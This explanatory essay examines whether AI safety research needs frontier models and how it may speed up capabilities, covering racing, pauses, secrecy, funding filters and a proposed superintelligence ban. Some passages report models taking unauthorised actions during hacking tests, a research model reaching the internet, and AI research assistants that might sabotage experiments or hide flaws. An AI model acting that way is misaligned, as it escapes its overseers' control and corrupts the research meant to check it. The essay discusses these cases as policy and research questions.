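Moonshot trained the new model both with and without the cuts, so we can be fairly confident that the cuts caused the difference of 9.5 points. They doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But the released model still kept about five-sixths of the improvement over Kimi K3, most likely because much of hacking is ordinary programming, which Moonshot had good reason to keep improving. On a general test of programming agents, the released model scored 65.7 percent, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 percent.

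This is a clear case of safety work that did not make a model more capable, at least at the task it targeted. To know whether the cuts also reduced the model's general skill, we would need the uncut version's score on the programming test. The work also suggests a limit to leaving out lessons in hacking, since a model that is good enough at programming will work out much of that material anyway, and anyone who downloads the model can try to teach it what the developer left out.

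## Whether safety research needs the most capable models

Safety research can help capabilities research, and capabilities research may also help safety research. According to *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*, Altman, the head of OpenAI, complained in early 2023 that people treat capabilities and alignment as orthogonal when "they're almost the same thing", and said that progress on each had helped the other. If safety research depends on ever more capable models, stopping capabilities research would hinder safety research too.

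The fullest version of this argument is in Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company gives four reasons for doing safety research on large models:

- Many of the most serious dangers might arise only in systems with nearly human abilities.
- Some safety methods work only on large models.
- Researchers need to know how methods and dangers change as models grow.
- If large models turn out to be very dangerous, only experiments on large models are likely to provide convincing evidence of it.

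The statement was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026. In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic also expects capabilities to improve rapidly and concludes that it must "quickly and dramatically" improve its preparedness.

These are reasons for safety researchers to have access to large models. To conclude that a safety-minded company should build them, Anthropic also has to assume that researchers elsewhere can't get enough access to models that other people have built.

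### Dangers and methods that need a capable model

Some dangers require a certain level of ability. A model can't deceive its overseers until it has some idea of what they know, and a team can't test a sabotage detector on a model too weak to sabotage anything. Anthropic expects some problems to appear only when AI systems understand their own situation or devise strategies that people can't follow.

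The evidence from experiments on emergent misalignment is more mixed. Schreiber and Goldstein found that insecure code produced the effect consistently only in very large models, so a team with only small models might have concluded that it didn't exist. But reckless medical advice produced it in all their models, so a better experiment removed the need for a larger model.

Some safety methods also work only with models above a certain size. Anthropic's examples are Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles, and debate between AIs. Both need a model that can produce useful criticism, and Christiano found that debate needed far larger models than he had expected. Training on human feedback, by contrast, already worked on simulated robots in 2017.

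However, research that needs a model of some minimum size doesn't necessarily need the newest one. Suppose debate works only once models reach a certain level of ability. The first team to try it needs a frontier model, but two years later many cheaper models will have passed that level, and researchers can use those instead. The need for frontier models lasts longest in work on the frontier itself, such as checking whether a new model is safe to release. Theoretical work on ideal agents doesn't need a model at all.

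Anthropic's point about growth is harder to answer. Researchers can compare small, medium and large models and extend the trend, but they can't be sure that the next model will follow it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, accept that it is often hard to tell whether results from weaker systems will apply to stronger ones. This uncertainty is a good reason to repeat important experiments on each new model, but not to develop that model sooner.

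### Who can get access

Researchers outside the companies have more access than the argument suggests. According to Anthropic's *Prioritising research on risks posed by AI*, the company has let selected outside researchers use Claude since 2022, before it was on sale. Anyone can also download a strong model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lets researchers examine its internal activity and retrain it. They usually can't do this with a model they reach only through a company's website.

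Outsiders are still at a disadvantage. A company chooses whom to admit to a research programme, and its own staff can study a model during training, when there is still time to change it. Anthropic adds that an organisation needs experience of putting safety research into real products quickly. Such experience is a practical advantage of working inside a company, but governments or companies could reduce the gap in access by letting more outsiders in, without training a more powerful model.

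In a 2023 statement, Anthropic acknowledged that its approach involved a difficult trade-off. It wanted to avoid speeding up the release of dangerous technology, but it didn't want the most careful researchers to work only with outdated models. It had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for research before offering it to the public. One commenter on *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety*, a forum discussion of the statement, accepted that Anthropic needed expensive models and therefore money, but worried that its race with OpenAI was speeding up AI progress.

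### Studying safety sooner by building faster

In a comment on the Altman interview, Christiano argued against scaling up models faster as a way to find their safety problems early. He advised researchers to do the work that succeeds with current models, design experiments that reveal problems sooner, and prepare to study more capable models once they are available. He called the question complicated but found OpenAI's and Anthropic's arguments for faster scaling unpersuasive.

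Christiano also explained why the claim that more capable models are safer can be misleading. A more capable model may understand better that people don't want it to harm them. But the risk of catastrophe depends on how safe models are when they become able to do serious harm. Reaching that point sooner doesn't help, because the weaker models were never going to cause a catastrophe.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum make a similar argument about racing, which they define as developing AI mainly to reach AGI before anyone else. If a race doubles the speed of development, each generation of models lasts half as long before a better one replaces it. Researchers then have half as long to learn from each generation, and they will have made less safety progress by the time any given level of capability arrives.

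An example shows why both sides can seem right. Suppose researchers produce one useful safety result a month with level 1 models, two a month with level 2 models, and so on. Suppose also that each level lasts 12 months without a race and 6 months with one.

| When we count | Safety results without a race | Safety results with a race |
|---|---|---|
| After 12 months | 12 | 18 |
| After 24 months | 36 | 60 |
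| When level 2 arrives | 12 | 6 |
| When level 3 arrives | 36 | 18 |
| When level 4 arrives | 72 | 36 |

The race has led to more safety research by any given date than there would have been without it, much as Altman would expect, but only half as much by the time models reach any given level of capability. If the danger comes from what models can do, the relevant comparison is by capability level.

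The example assumes that the amount of safety research per month depends only on the models. If racing brought in enough money to double the output of safety research, the two columns would match at every level. Racing also would not reduce the amount of safety research if researchers ran out of useful work on each generation within six months. Neither seems likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to draw people and computing power away from safety, and they cite reports that OpenAI did not give its superintelligence alignment team the 20 percent of computing power it had promised. OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024.

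This argument is about the speed of the whole field, so it doesn't rule out every version of Anthropic's strategy. A careful company could stay just behind the leaders and study models nearly as capable as theirs without causing anyone to speed up. But that defence gets weaker if the company takes the lead or its rivals speed up to stay ahead.

### Safety progress, risk evaluation and capability restraint

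Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, divides the means of developing AI safely into three:

- Safety progress is our ability to develop new levels of AI capability safely.
- Risk evaluation is our ability to track and forecast how risky a given development would be.
- Capability restraint is our ability to steer or hold back development when safety requires it.

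Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, gives the example of a company that has built a level 4 model and knows how to handle models up to level 5. It can safely build a level 5 model. If it plans to go straight to level 7, risk evaluation should reveal the danger, and capability restraint would let the company wait until safety progress has caught up.

Much of the research that most needs frontier models is risk evaluation, including tests for dangerous skills. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that such research loses much of its value if nobody is able to stop. A team might prove that a new model could help build a biological weapon, but in an all-out race its company would release the model anyway. The convincing evidence of danger that Anthropic hopes to produce would lose value in the same way. Access to frontier models is therefore more useful when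 companies are able to slow down, and a company that gains access by racing may make its own findings less useful.

Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies called for tools to deliberately slow the automated development of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's top scientist, expected developers to slow down voluntarily.

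By September, OpenAI and Anthropic had taken steps to pause training while they investigated incidents in which their models took unauthorised actions. According to Fortune, the incidents occurred during tests of the models' hacking skills, and some of the actions caused or could have caused real-world harm. Testing a frontier model can therefore be unsafe, even when the aim is to find out how dangerous it is.

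From September 20 to October 1, 2026, OpenAI paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models. It explained that November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*, that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. Such a pause interrupts the research for which the newest models are most useful, though researchers can still study older models or strengthen the barriers around new ones. OpenAI has since run its frontier training without live internet access, and has its strongest models continually test the containment. This safety work benefits from frontier models because a weaker model might miss an escape route that a stronger one would find.

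### What a longer pause could achieve

A pause doesn't have to stop safety research. Carlsmith thinks a pause's main purpose should be to allow alignment research on real AI systems, including research done by AI systems themselves. He would prefer a set of rules to a single long halt. The rules would apply at each new level of capability and let development continue when it meets the standard. A company could also drop out of the race on its own and keep publishing safety research. It would probably have more resources for that research, but its models would fall behind.

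Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic. They think people are unlikely to solve alignment at their present level of intelligence, and would use a pause to make humans more intelligent first. Carlsmith replies that enhancing human intelligence would probably take more than a decade if it relied on changing biological brains, and he doubts a pause could last that long.

His doubt comes mostly from improvements in algorithms, which are much harder to monitor than large data centres. He cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. If a secret project has a share *s* of the leader's computing power and the leader stands still, the project catches up in

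8 × log<sub>2</sub>(1/*s*) months

With a tenth of the leader's computing power, this takes a little over two years, and about four and a half with a hundredth. A pause might slow algorithmic progress, and automated research might speed it up. Carlsmith thinks an international pause could probably hold for at least a few years, which he expects to be the most valuable years for safety research.

Delay also has a downside if safe superintelligence would prevent deaths. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and Carlsmith puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at about 0.1 percent. On a simple model, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by about 1 percentage point, counting the lives of people now, or about 0.1 percentage points, counting the survival of civilisation. He thinks research could easily reduce the risk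 by that much each year for several years, though perhaps not for decades.

Whether rivals would agree to slow down is another matter. People often compare the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. Carlsmith argues that the danger of extinction can change this. In his example, the chance of extinction is 50 percent if you build superintelligence first, 60 percent if your rival does, and 10 percent if neither of you rushes. To complete the example, suppose that surviving is worth 100 to you if you win, 50 if your rival wins, and 75 if you both go slowly:

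- you rush and your rival doesn't: 0.5 × 100 = 50
- your rival rushes and you don't: 0.4 × 50 = 20
- neither of you rushes: 0.9 × 75 = 67.5

You do better to go slowly if your rival is going slowly, but you may do better to rush if your rival is rushing, since winning gives you 50 and losing only 20. Each side's choice therefore depends on what it expects the other to do, so confident claims that a race is unavoidable can help to cause one. The example works only if both sides believe the risk is high, because a government that thought the risk was close to zero would rush whatever its rival did.

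### Bengio's call to leave

On October 8, 2026, deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio published an open letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He accepts the best argument for staying, that employees have far more information and resources than the public. But he thinks safety work there isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also writes that the companies have given safety research a lower priority while pushing towards AI that improves itself.

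Part of Bengio's argument is about self-deception. He says he long played down the dangers of his own research because he loved it and assumed that someone would find solutions in time. A researcher who needs a frontier model to do interesting work has a similar reason to believe that safety depends on frontier models. The belief may still be true, but this is a reason to want evidence from people who have less at stake.

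The case for staying had come up a month earlier, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and urged others to reconsider their work. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, chose to stay despite thinking the risk was serious. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* describes the dilemma behind both decisions, in which people fear that stopping will leave the frontier to whoever worries least about it. Bengio rejects the companies' version of this argument, in which each claims it must build the technology first because no other company will use it responsibly.

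Bengio's alternative is LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have committed more than $200 million to it, and he hopes to raise billions more. These sums suggest that he, like Anthropic, expects important safety research to need a lot of computing power. The two disagree mainly about whether that research has to happen in a company that sells frontier models.

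Whether a safety researcher should leave an AI company probably depends on their work. Someone who studies how networks represent information could continue elsewhere with a model like Kimi K3.1 Pro. Someone who tests unreleased models would lose access to them, and the company might replace that person with someone less careful, or with nobody. But that access is worth much less if the company ignores the tests.

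### When AI systems do both kinds of research

Researchers have so far used models mostly as objects of study, but increasingly they also use them to do the research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give this as one of the two main reasons to think alignment research depends on frontier progress, and it may be the stronger one. Researchers can often study an old model instead of a new one, but when a model assists with the research, a more capable one will usually find more mistakes and run more experiments.

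Automating safety research makes it harder to separate from capabilities research. An AI system that can design experiments, write code and analyse results can use those skills to look for deception in a model or to make the model more powerful. A company that improves its automated safety researcher has probably also improved its automated capabilities researcher. The balance between safety and capabilities then depends heavily on how the company divides its computing power, as in Gan's model.

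*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that automation may speed up capabilities research more than safety research because safety is harder to measure. A program can score thousands of attempts to improve a model at mathematics, but attempts to make a model honest are much harder to score, especially if the model can hide its misbehaviour. Suppose automation makes capabilities research ten times as fast and safety research four times as fast. By the time each new level of capability arrives, researchers will have done only 40 percent as much safety work as they would have without automation. If output grew in proportion to effort, a company would have to put 2.5 times as much effort into safety to make up the difference.

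Nobody yet has good data on how much AI speeds up safety research compared with capabilities research. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies test AI systems on safety tasks and capabilities tasks separately, and ask staff on safety teams and other teams how much AI speeds up their work. Testing is more objective, but most existing tests are about software engineering. Surveys cover a wider range of work, though people may misjudge how much time they save. A company could also run trials that compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two together, but these would cost more.

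Automation also affects how well people can supervise the research. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems leave detailed records, and that people who no longer write routine code could spend more time checking results. But those people might instead use the time to advance capabilities, or lose the practical knowledge they need to notice errors, and companies might employ fewer of them. A company can test its safeguards by instructing an AI system to sabotage an experiment in a controlled setting and counting how often they catch it, although this doesn't show how often a system would try sabotage on its own.

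A misaligned AI doing safety research might hide the problems it was supposed to find, so researchers may do better to use a somewhat weaker model that they understand well than the most capable one available. Carlsmith thinks it is especially worthwhile to learn how to make automated alignment researchers safe. He also thinks that a pause would have to leave these automated researchers enough computing power to work with, and that even if AI did nearly all of the alignment research, the amount of time it had would still matter.

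## Whether effects on capabilities should stop safety research

Some safety research makes AI more capable, which may bring dangerous systems closer. Whether such research is still worth doing depends on how much it improves safety and how much sooner those systems would arrive. It would clearly be worth bringing them forward by an hour to solve a serious safety problem, but not by a year to fix a minor fault.

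### An estimate of the harm

In a forum debate about whether safety researchers should avoid speeding up AI, one commenter said the argument needed numbers and suggested three:

- A is the number of researchers working on existential safety divided by the number of all AI researchers. The commenter guessed 1 to 10 percent, depending on how broadly one defines safety work.
- B is how much those researchers advance capabilities if they ignore side effects, as a share of how much they would advance them by trying to. The guess was 10 percent.
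- C is how many times worse it is to speed up capabilities by a month than it is good to speed up safety research by a month. The guess was 10.

The harm, as a share of the benefit, is then

A × B × C = 0.01 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.01, or 0.1 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.1

Suppose safety researchers are 10 percent of the field. If they all spent a month on capabilities, they would advance capabilities by roughly a tenth of a month. Their safety work would advance capabilities only a tenth as much, or about seven hours. If each of those hours counts ten times as much as an hour of safety research, they cancel out three days of the month's safety research, or 10 percent. If safety researchers are only 1 percent of the field, the harm is 1 percent of the benefit.

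The harm would equal the benefit if C were 1 / (A × B), which is 100 if safety researchers are 10 percent of the field and 1,000 if they are 1 percent.

The commenter thought even these figures were probably too high, because the calculation treats capabilities research as the only thing that brings powerful AI closer. The commenter put its share below 30 percent, with the rest coming from causes such as better chips, experience with products and a growing workforce. This lowered the commenter's estimate of the harm to about 1 percent of the benefit.

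### How far to trust the numbers

Counting researchers may understate safety's share of the work. In Gan's model, for example, safety starts with about 9 percent of the company's research computing power. As AI systems do more of the research, computing power may become a better measure than headcount.

A and C are also connected. A smaller A makes the harm look smaller, because fewer people are producing side effects. But a tenth as many people may also achieve only a tenth as much for safety in a month, which would raise C from 10 to 100 and leave the harm at 10 percent of the benefit.

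The commenter thought people disagreed mostly about B. Many in the safety community seemed to put it closer to 100 percent, or even 1,000 percent for good alignment work. The table shows the harm as a share of the benefit if C is 10.

| B | Safety researchers are 1% of the field | Safety researchers are 10% of the field |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 10% |
| 100% | 10% | 100% |
| 1,000% | 100% | 1,000% |

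B could be above 100 percent only if safety researchers advanced capabilities more by accident than they could on purpose. One possible reason to believe this is that safety researchers have unusually original ideas, as a participant in another discussion suggested, with human feedback as the main example. Someone replied that capabilities researchers also have plenty of original ideas, and that the field has consistently overvalued such ideas compared with spending more money on larger models. On this view, safety-minded people sped up AI mostly when they meant to, as when OpenAI trained GPT-3.

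A few projects can also have much larger effects than the average. By the commenter's figures, all safety research in the five years between the 2017 paper on human feedback and the release of ChatGPT would have brought powerful AI forward by 2 to 18 days. Christiano's critic blamed human feedback alone for a speedup of four to eight weeks. If the critic was right, one method had a larger effect than the commenter estimated for the whole field, so researchers would do better to estimate B for their own project than to rely on the average.

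C depends on what else people do with the time. The commenter chose 10, assuming that society's other preparations for AI matter much more than safety research, and expected the number to rise as the world began to respond. It may have risen already, now that companies have paused training and lawmakers are debating bans. C would also be higher if Nate Soares is right that alignment research has to proceed largely one step at a time, while companies can divide capabilities research among many people. The commenter disagreed with him. Still, C would reach 100 only if a month of delay were worth as much as 100 months of safety research.

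None of this applies to research that doesn't make AI safer, because any harm outweighs a benefit of zero. The commenter suspected that the real disagreement was often about whether the research makes AI safer, and pointed out that useless research would be a waste even if it had no side effects.

Avoiding side effects on capabilities has downsides too. If researchers gave up 30 percent of safety topics, they would crowd into the rest and get in each other's way. One commenter guessed that this would be at least two to four times as bad as shrinking every topic a little.

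### Critch's objection

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that no kind of technical AI research is safe in itself. An obedient AI can help its user build a dangerous one, for example by writing the code. Tools for looking inside a model help developers improve it faster. A truthful AI will also give true answers to someone building an unsafe system. He thinks safety advances almost always bring powerful AI closer because companies quickly use them in their products and in their developers' tools.

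Critch's claim is more compatible with the estimate than it sounds, because it is about how often safety research speeds up AI, not by how much, and seven hours a month would count. But his point about developers' tools is a reason to think B has risen, since a coding assistant that follows instructions better also speeds up capabilities research.

Critch doesn't think speeding up AI is always bad, because if powerful AI arrived late, the world might have built so many chips by then that its abilities could grow very quickly, almost overnight. He was also glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public understand what was coming. His advice to consider who will use one's results helps someone choosing an employer, but it is harder to follow when publishing a paper, since anyone can use the results.

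### The case for stopping

Some people go further than Critch. In a short forum post, one writer argued that people should stop AI safety research, or at least do it in secret. The writer's reasoning was that AI systems now fail in obvious, manageable ways, and that fixing those failures will leave us with ones we can't understand or anticipate. Without the fixes, the writer argued, capabilities would advance somewhat more slowly, and developers would have to answer to the public while the harm was still manageable.

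One reply was that if more than ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, moving every safety researcher to capabilities would speed up capabilities work by less than 10 percent, whereas stopping safety research would leave nobody working on safety. Another participant doubted that developers would slow down, since they might try to compensate for unreliable models by building more capable ones. The subtle failures may also exist already, and leaving the obvious ones unfixed would not make the subtle ones easier to find.

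The case for stopping is more convincing for some kinds of research than others. One participant complained that hardly anyone can explain how current work on adjusting and inspecting language models will lead to a safe superintelligence. A defender answered that people usually solve hard problems by solving easier ones first. Engineers, for instance, learned how simple control systems fail long before they landed rockets on barges. That is a reasonable expectation for most technologies, but rocket engineers could try again after a crash, which may not be possible after a superintelligence fails.

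One compromise is to focus on problems that appear only in systems more powerful than today's, because companies gain little from solving them now. But researchers may not know what those problems are until the systems exist.

### Unreliability as a brake

Safety research can also bring danger closer without making any model more capable. Nobody would buy a cleaning robot that occasionally killed a baby. If a safety researcher fixes this fault, the company can sell the robot and spend the profits on developing a more powerful one.

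Suppose a company will release a system if it estimates the risk of catastrophe at below 10 percent. The public would insist on a much lower limit, but the company accepts more risk because it would bear only a small part of the loss. Without safety research the risk is 20 percent, so the company doesn't release the system. Safety research then cuts the risk to 8 percent, and the company releases it. The system is safer than it was, but its release has raised the public's risk from zero to 8 percent. If the company would have released the system anyway, the same research would have reduced the public's risk from 20 percent to 8 percent.

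Safety and reliability problems slow AI companies down only some of the time. Unreliability didn't stop Microsoft from releasing Sydney, but a safety incident led OpenAI to pause work on its most capable models in September 2026. Safety research's effect on capabilities is most worrying if the research fixes the faults that customers notice and not the ones that could cause a catastrophe, because the product will then seem safer than it is.

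Companies have good reason to fix faults that put customers off, so outside funders could leave that work to them and pay for research that no single company would profit from, such as the theory of ideal agents. If funders are unsure whether a line of research does more good than harm, they have some reason to continue it, because it is easier to stop a research programme than to restart one.

Some safety researchers think this commercial effect is very small compared with the effect of working directly on capabilities. They add that the objection is too broad, because it would count against even warning people about AI, which can also attract investment to it.

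### Alignment methods in the wrong hands

Better alignment can also help people with bad goals. *Misalignment or misuse?* argues that a dictator who wanted to use an AI for a long, complicated plan would need it to follow instructions reliably, which is what many alignment methods are for.

The paper considers misuse by users and by designers. Anyone with access to a chatbot can try to trick it into helping them. Designers can retrain a system to serve new goals, using the same methods that made it harmless, and if they publish the model's parameters, anyone else can do so too. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but the paper argues that a model with little training in helpfulness or honesty would be much less dangerous to begin with.

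Some kinds of alignment may carry less of this risk. An AI that shared its designers' current goals but did not adopt their later ones would be harder to use for a long plan, though its goals might soon be out of date. Making models harder to trick could reduce misuse without giving anyone finer control over them. The paper also recommends slowing the race between companies, requiring outside risk assessments before release, and clarifying who is liable for harm. According to the paper, these measures should reduce the risks of both misuse and AI takeover.

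Misuse has already begun. According to *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit*, China's internet regulator reportedly requires companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions for testing whether a model's answers are "safe", and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. The paper also reports that Elon Musk publicly promised to "fix" answers he disliked from Grok, his company's chatbot, and that its tone soon changed.

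Since the basic methods are public, stopping safety research now would not take them away from censors. It might keep censors from getting better versions, but it would also deny those versions to developers trying to prevent serious harm. Measuring capabilities externalities would not reveal the harm from censorship either, because a model can become a better censor without becoming more capable in general.

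### Keeping results secret

In 2018, MIRI formalized its secrecy about its research by announcing that it would keep most new results internal unless it explicitly decided to publish them. Two years later, it reported limited progress on the research it had started in 2017. It has since concluded that the kind of technical research it was funding would not succeed in time, and has turned to advocacy. The secrecy made it harder for outsiders to find mistakes or build on the work, though this history doesn't show that it caused the disappointing results.

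The commenter estimated that secrecy could at best prevent a harm worth 1 to 10 percent of the benefit of safety research, so it would be worthwhile only if it slowed that research by a smaller percentage. One participant in the debate about stopping used the example of a 50 percent slowdown, which would do far more harm than secrecy could prevent. But secrecy could still make sense for a single result with an unusually large effect on capabilities.

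Secrets also leak when people change jobs. Another participant wanted safety organisations to be able to threaten employees with decades in prison for taking secrets to a careless company, as secret military projects can. Few researchers would accept a job on those terms. Even if an AI company keeps its safety research secret, its own capabilities researchers may still be able to use it.

### Funding only projects that pass a test

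The agency in the scheme that Kapelko proposed in June 2026 would fund a safety project only if its measured correlation with capabilities, ρ, was below a set limit. The agency hopes to make AI safe before companies release dangerous systems. Its money succeeds in a simplified version of the model if

money × [a(1 − ρ) − bρ] > target

Here *a* measures how much the money spent on safety helps, and *b* measures how much the money that leaks into capabilities hurts. The agency can reach the target only if ρ is below a / (a + b). If *a* is 1 and *b* is 4, the limit is 0.2.

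| ρ | Money needed, compared with ρ = 0 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times as much |
| 0.10 | 2 times |
| 0.15 | 4 times |
| 0.19 | 20 times |
| 0.20 or more | No amount is enough |

A stricter version of the model accounts for the time safety research takes to accumulate. Once the agency is already spending a great deal, quadrupling its budget only halves the time needed to make AI safe, but cuts the time until dangerous systems arrive to nearly a quarter. Even a small leak into capabilities can then make extra spending counterproductive.

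Kapelko's filter depends on measuring ρ for each project, but the method it relies on ranks existing models on a benchmark, so it can't score a new theory. Kapelko accepts that there is no agreed test for interpretability research and that some leakage may be unavoidable, but argues that an imperfect filter would still improve on current funding, which has no filter.

The filter could reject useful work, such as a project that improved calibration and left accuracy unchanged. An applicant could also pass the test unfairly by choosing a benchmark with noisy scores, which would lower the correlation. Kapelko wants the agency to publish its measurements and decisions, which would help critics catch such tricks. But even if applicants measured honestly, the test would miss the effect on sales. A method that stops a chatbot from insulting customers could make it profitable without changing its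 exam scores.

### Sharing what gives rivals no advantage

*The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) lists priorities for safety research that came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. It suggests that AI companies could voluntarily share research that gives them little competitive edge, much as Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety while competing to sell aircraft. This research includes some ways of evaluating risks, standards for managing them, and methods of verification. One example is an agreed threshold at which a model's skill at cyberattacks would count as unacceptable.

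This test is easier to apply than a correlation, because companies have a good idea of what would help their rivals. But it is a better guide to what companies will share than to which research is worth doing. By this standard, OpenAI would have had good reason not to share its work on human feedback, since that work led to a much better product. A company could also exaggerate the commercial value of a safety method to avoid sharing it, or share only research it considered unimportant.

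The approach wouldn't preserve the slowing effect of unreliability, and Song and colleagues don't want it to. They hope that trustworthy systems will help people "embrace AI with confidence" and leave as much room as possible for innovation.

### Banning systems instead of research

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would restrict AI systems based on what they can do. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary from Sanders' office, the bill would ban systems that match or exceed human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that "can easily be modified" to do so. It would also ban systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, and would pause development of other advanced AI until a new federal regulator had set rules.

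Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that violating the proposed ban could bring up to 20 years in prison. According to the article, several employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but it is unlikely to pass Congress.

Nobody could escape such a ban by calling a project safety research, because the researcher's purpose would make no difference. That is an advantage over rules that try to classify research, but it could also block useful work. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI 'Superintelligence'* quotes a statement from Sanders's office that the ban would cover systems with "dangerous abilities like subverting shutdown commands". A team might want to train a small model to resist being shut down in order to test ways of detecting such resistance. The statement doesn't mention safety research, so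 the team would have to check the bill's detailed wording or the regulator's rules to find out whether this was legal.

Critics also object to the ban's scope. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that AI already in use has the traits the bill would outlaw. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposed the plan when its sponsors announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he calls a permanent ban excessive but accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, until people have much better ideas about regulation and alignment.

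Companies could try to evade the ban by moving abroad, which is one reason the bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements. They could also avoid running tests that would show what their systems can do. The ban would then discourage research that regulators would need to enforce it.

Congress or the regulator could exempt safety research from the pause, but would then have to define "safety research". A broad definition would let companies keep improving their products. In 2022, for example, OpenAI could truthfully have described InstructGPT as alignment research.
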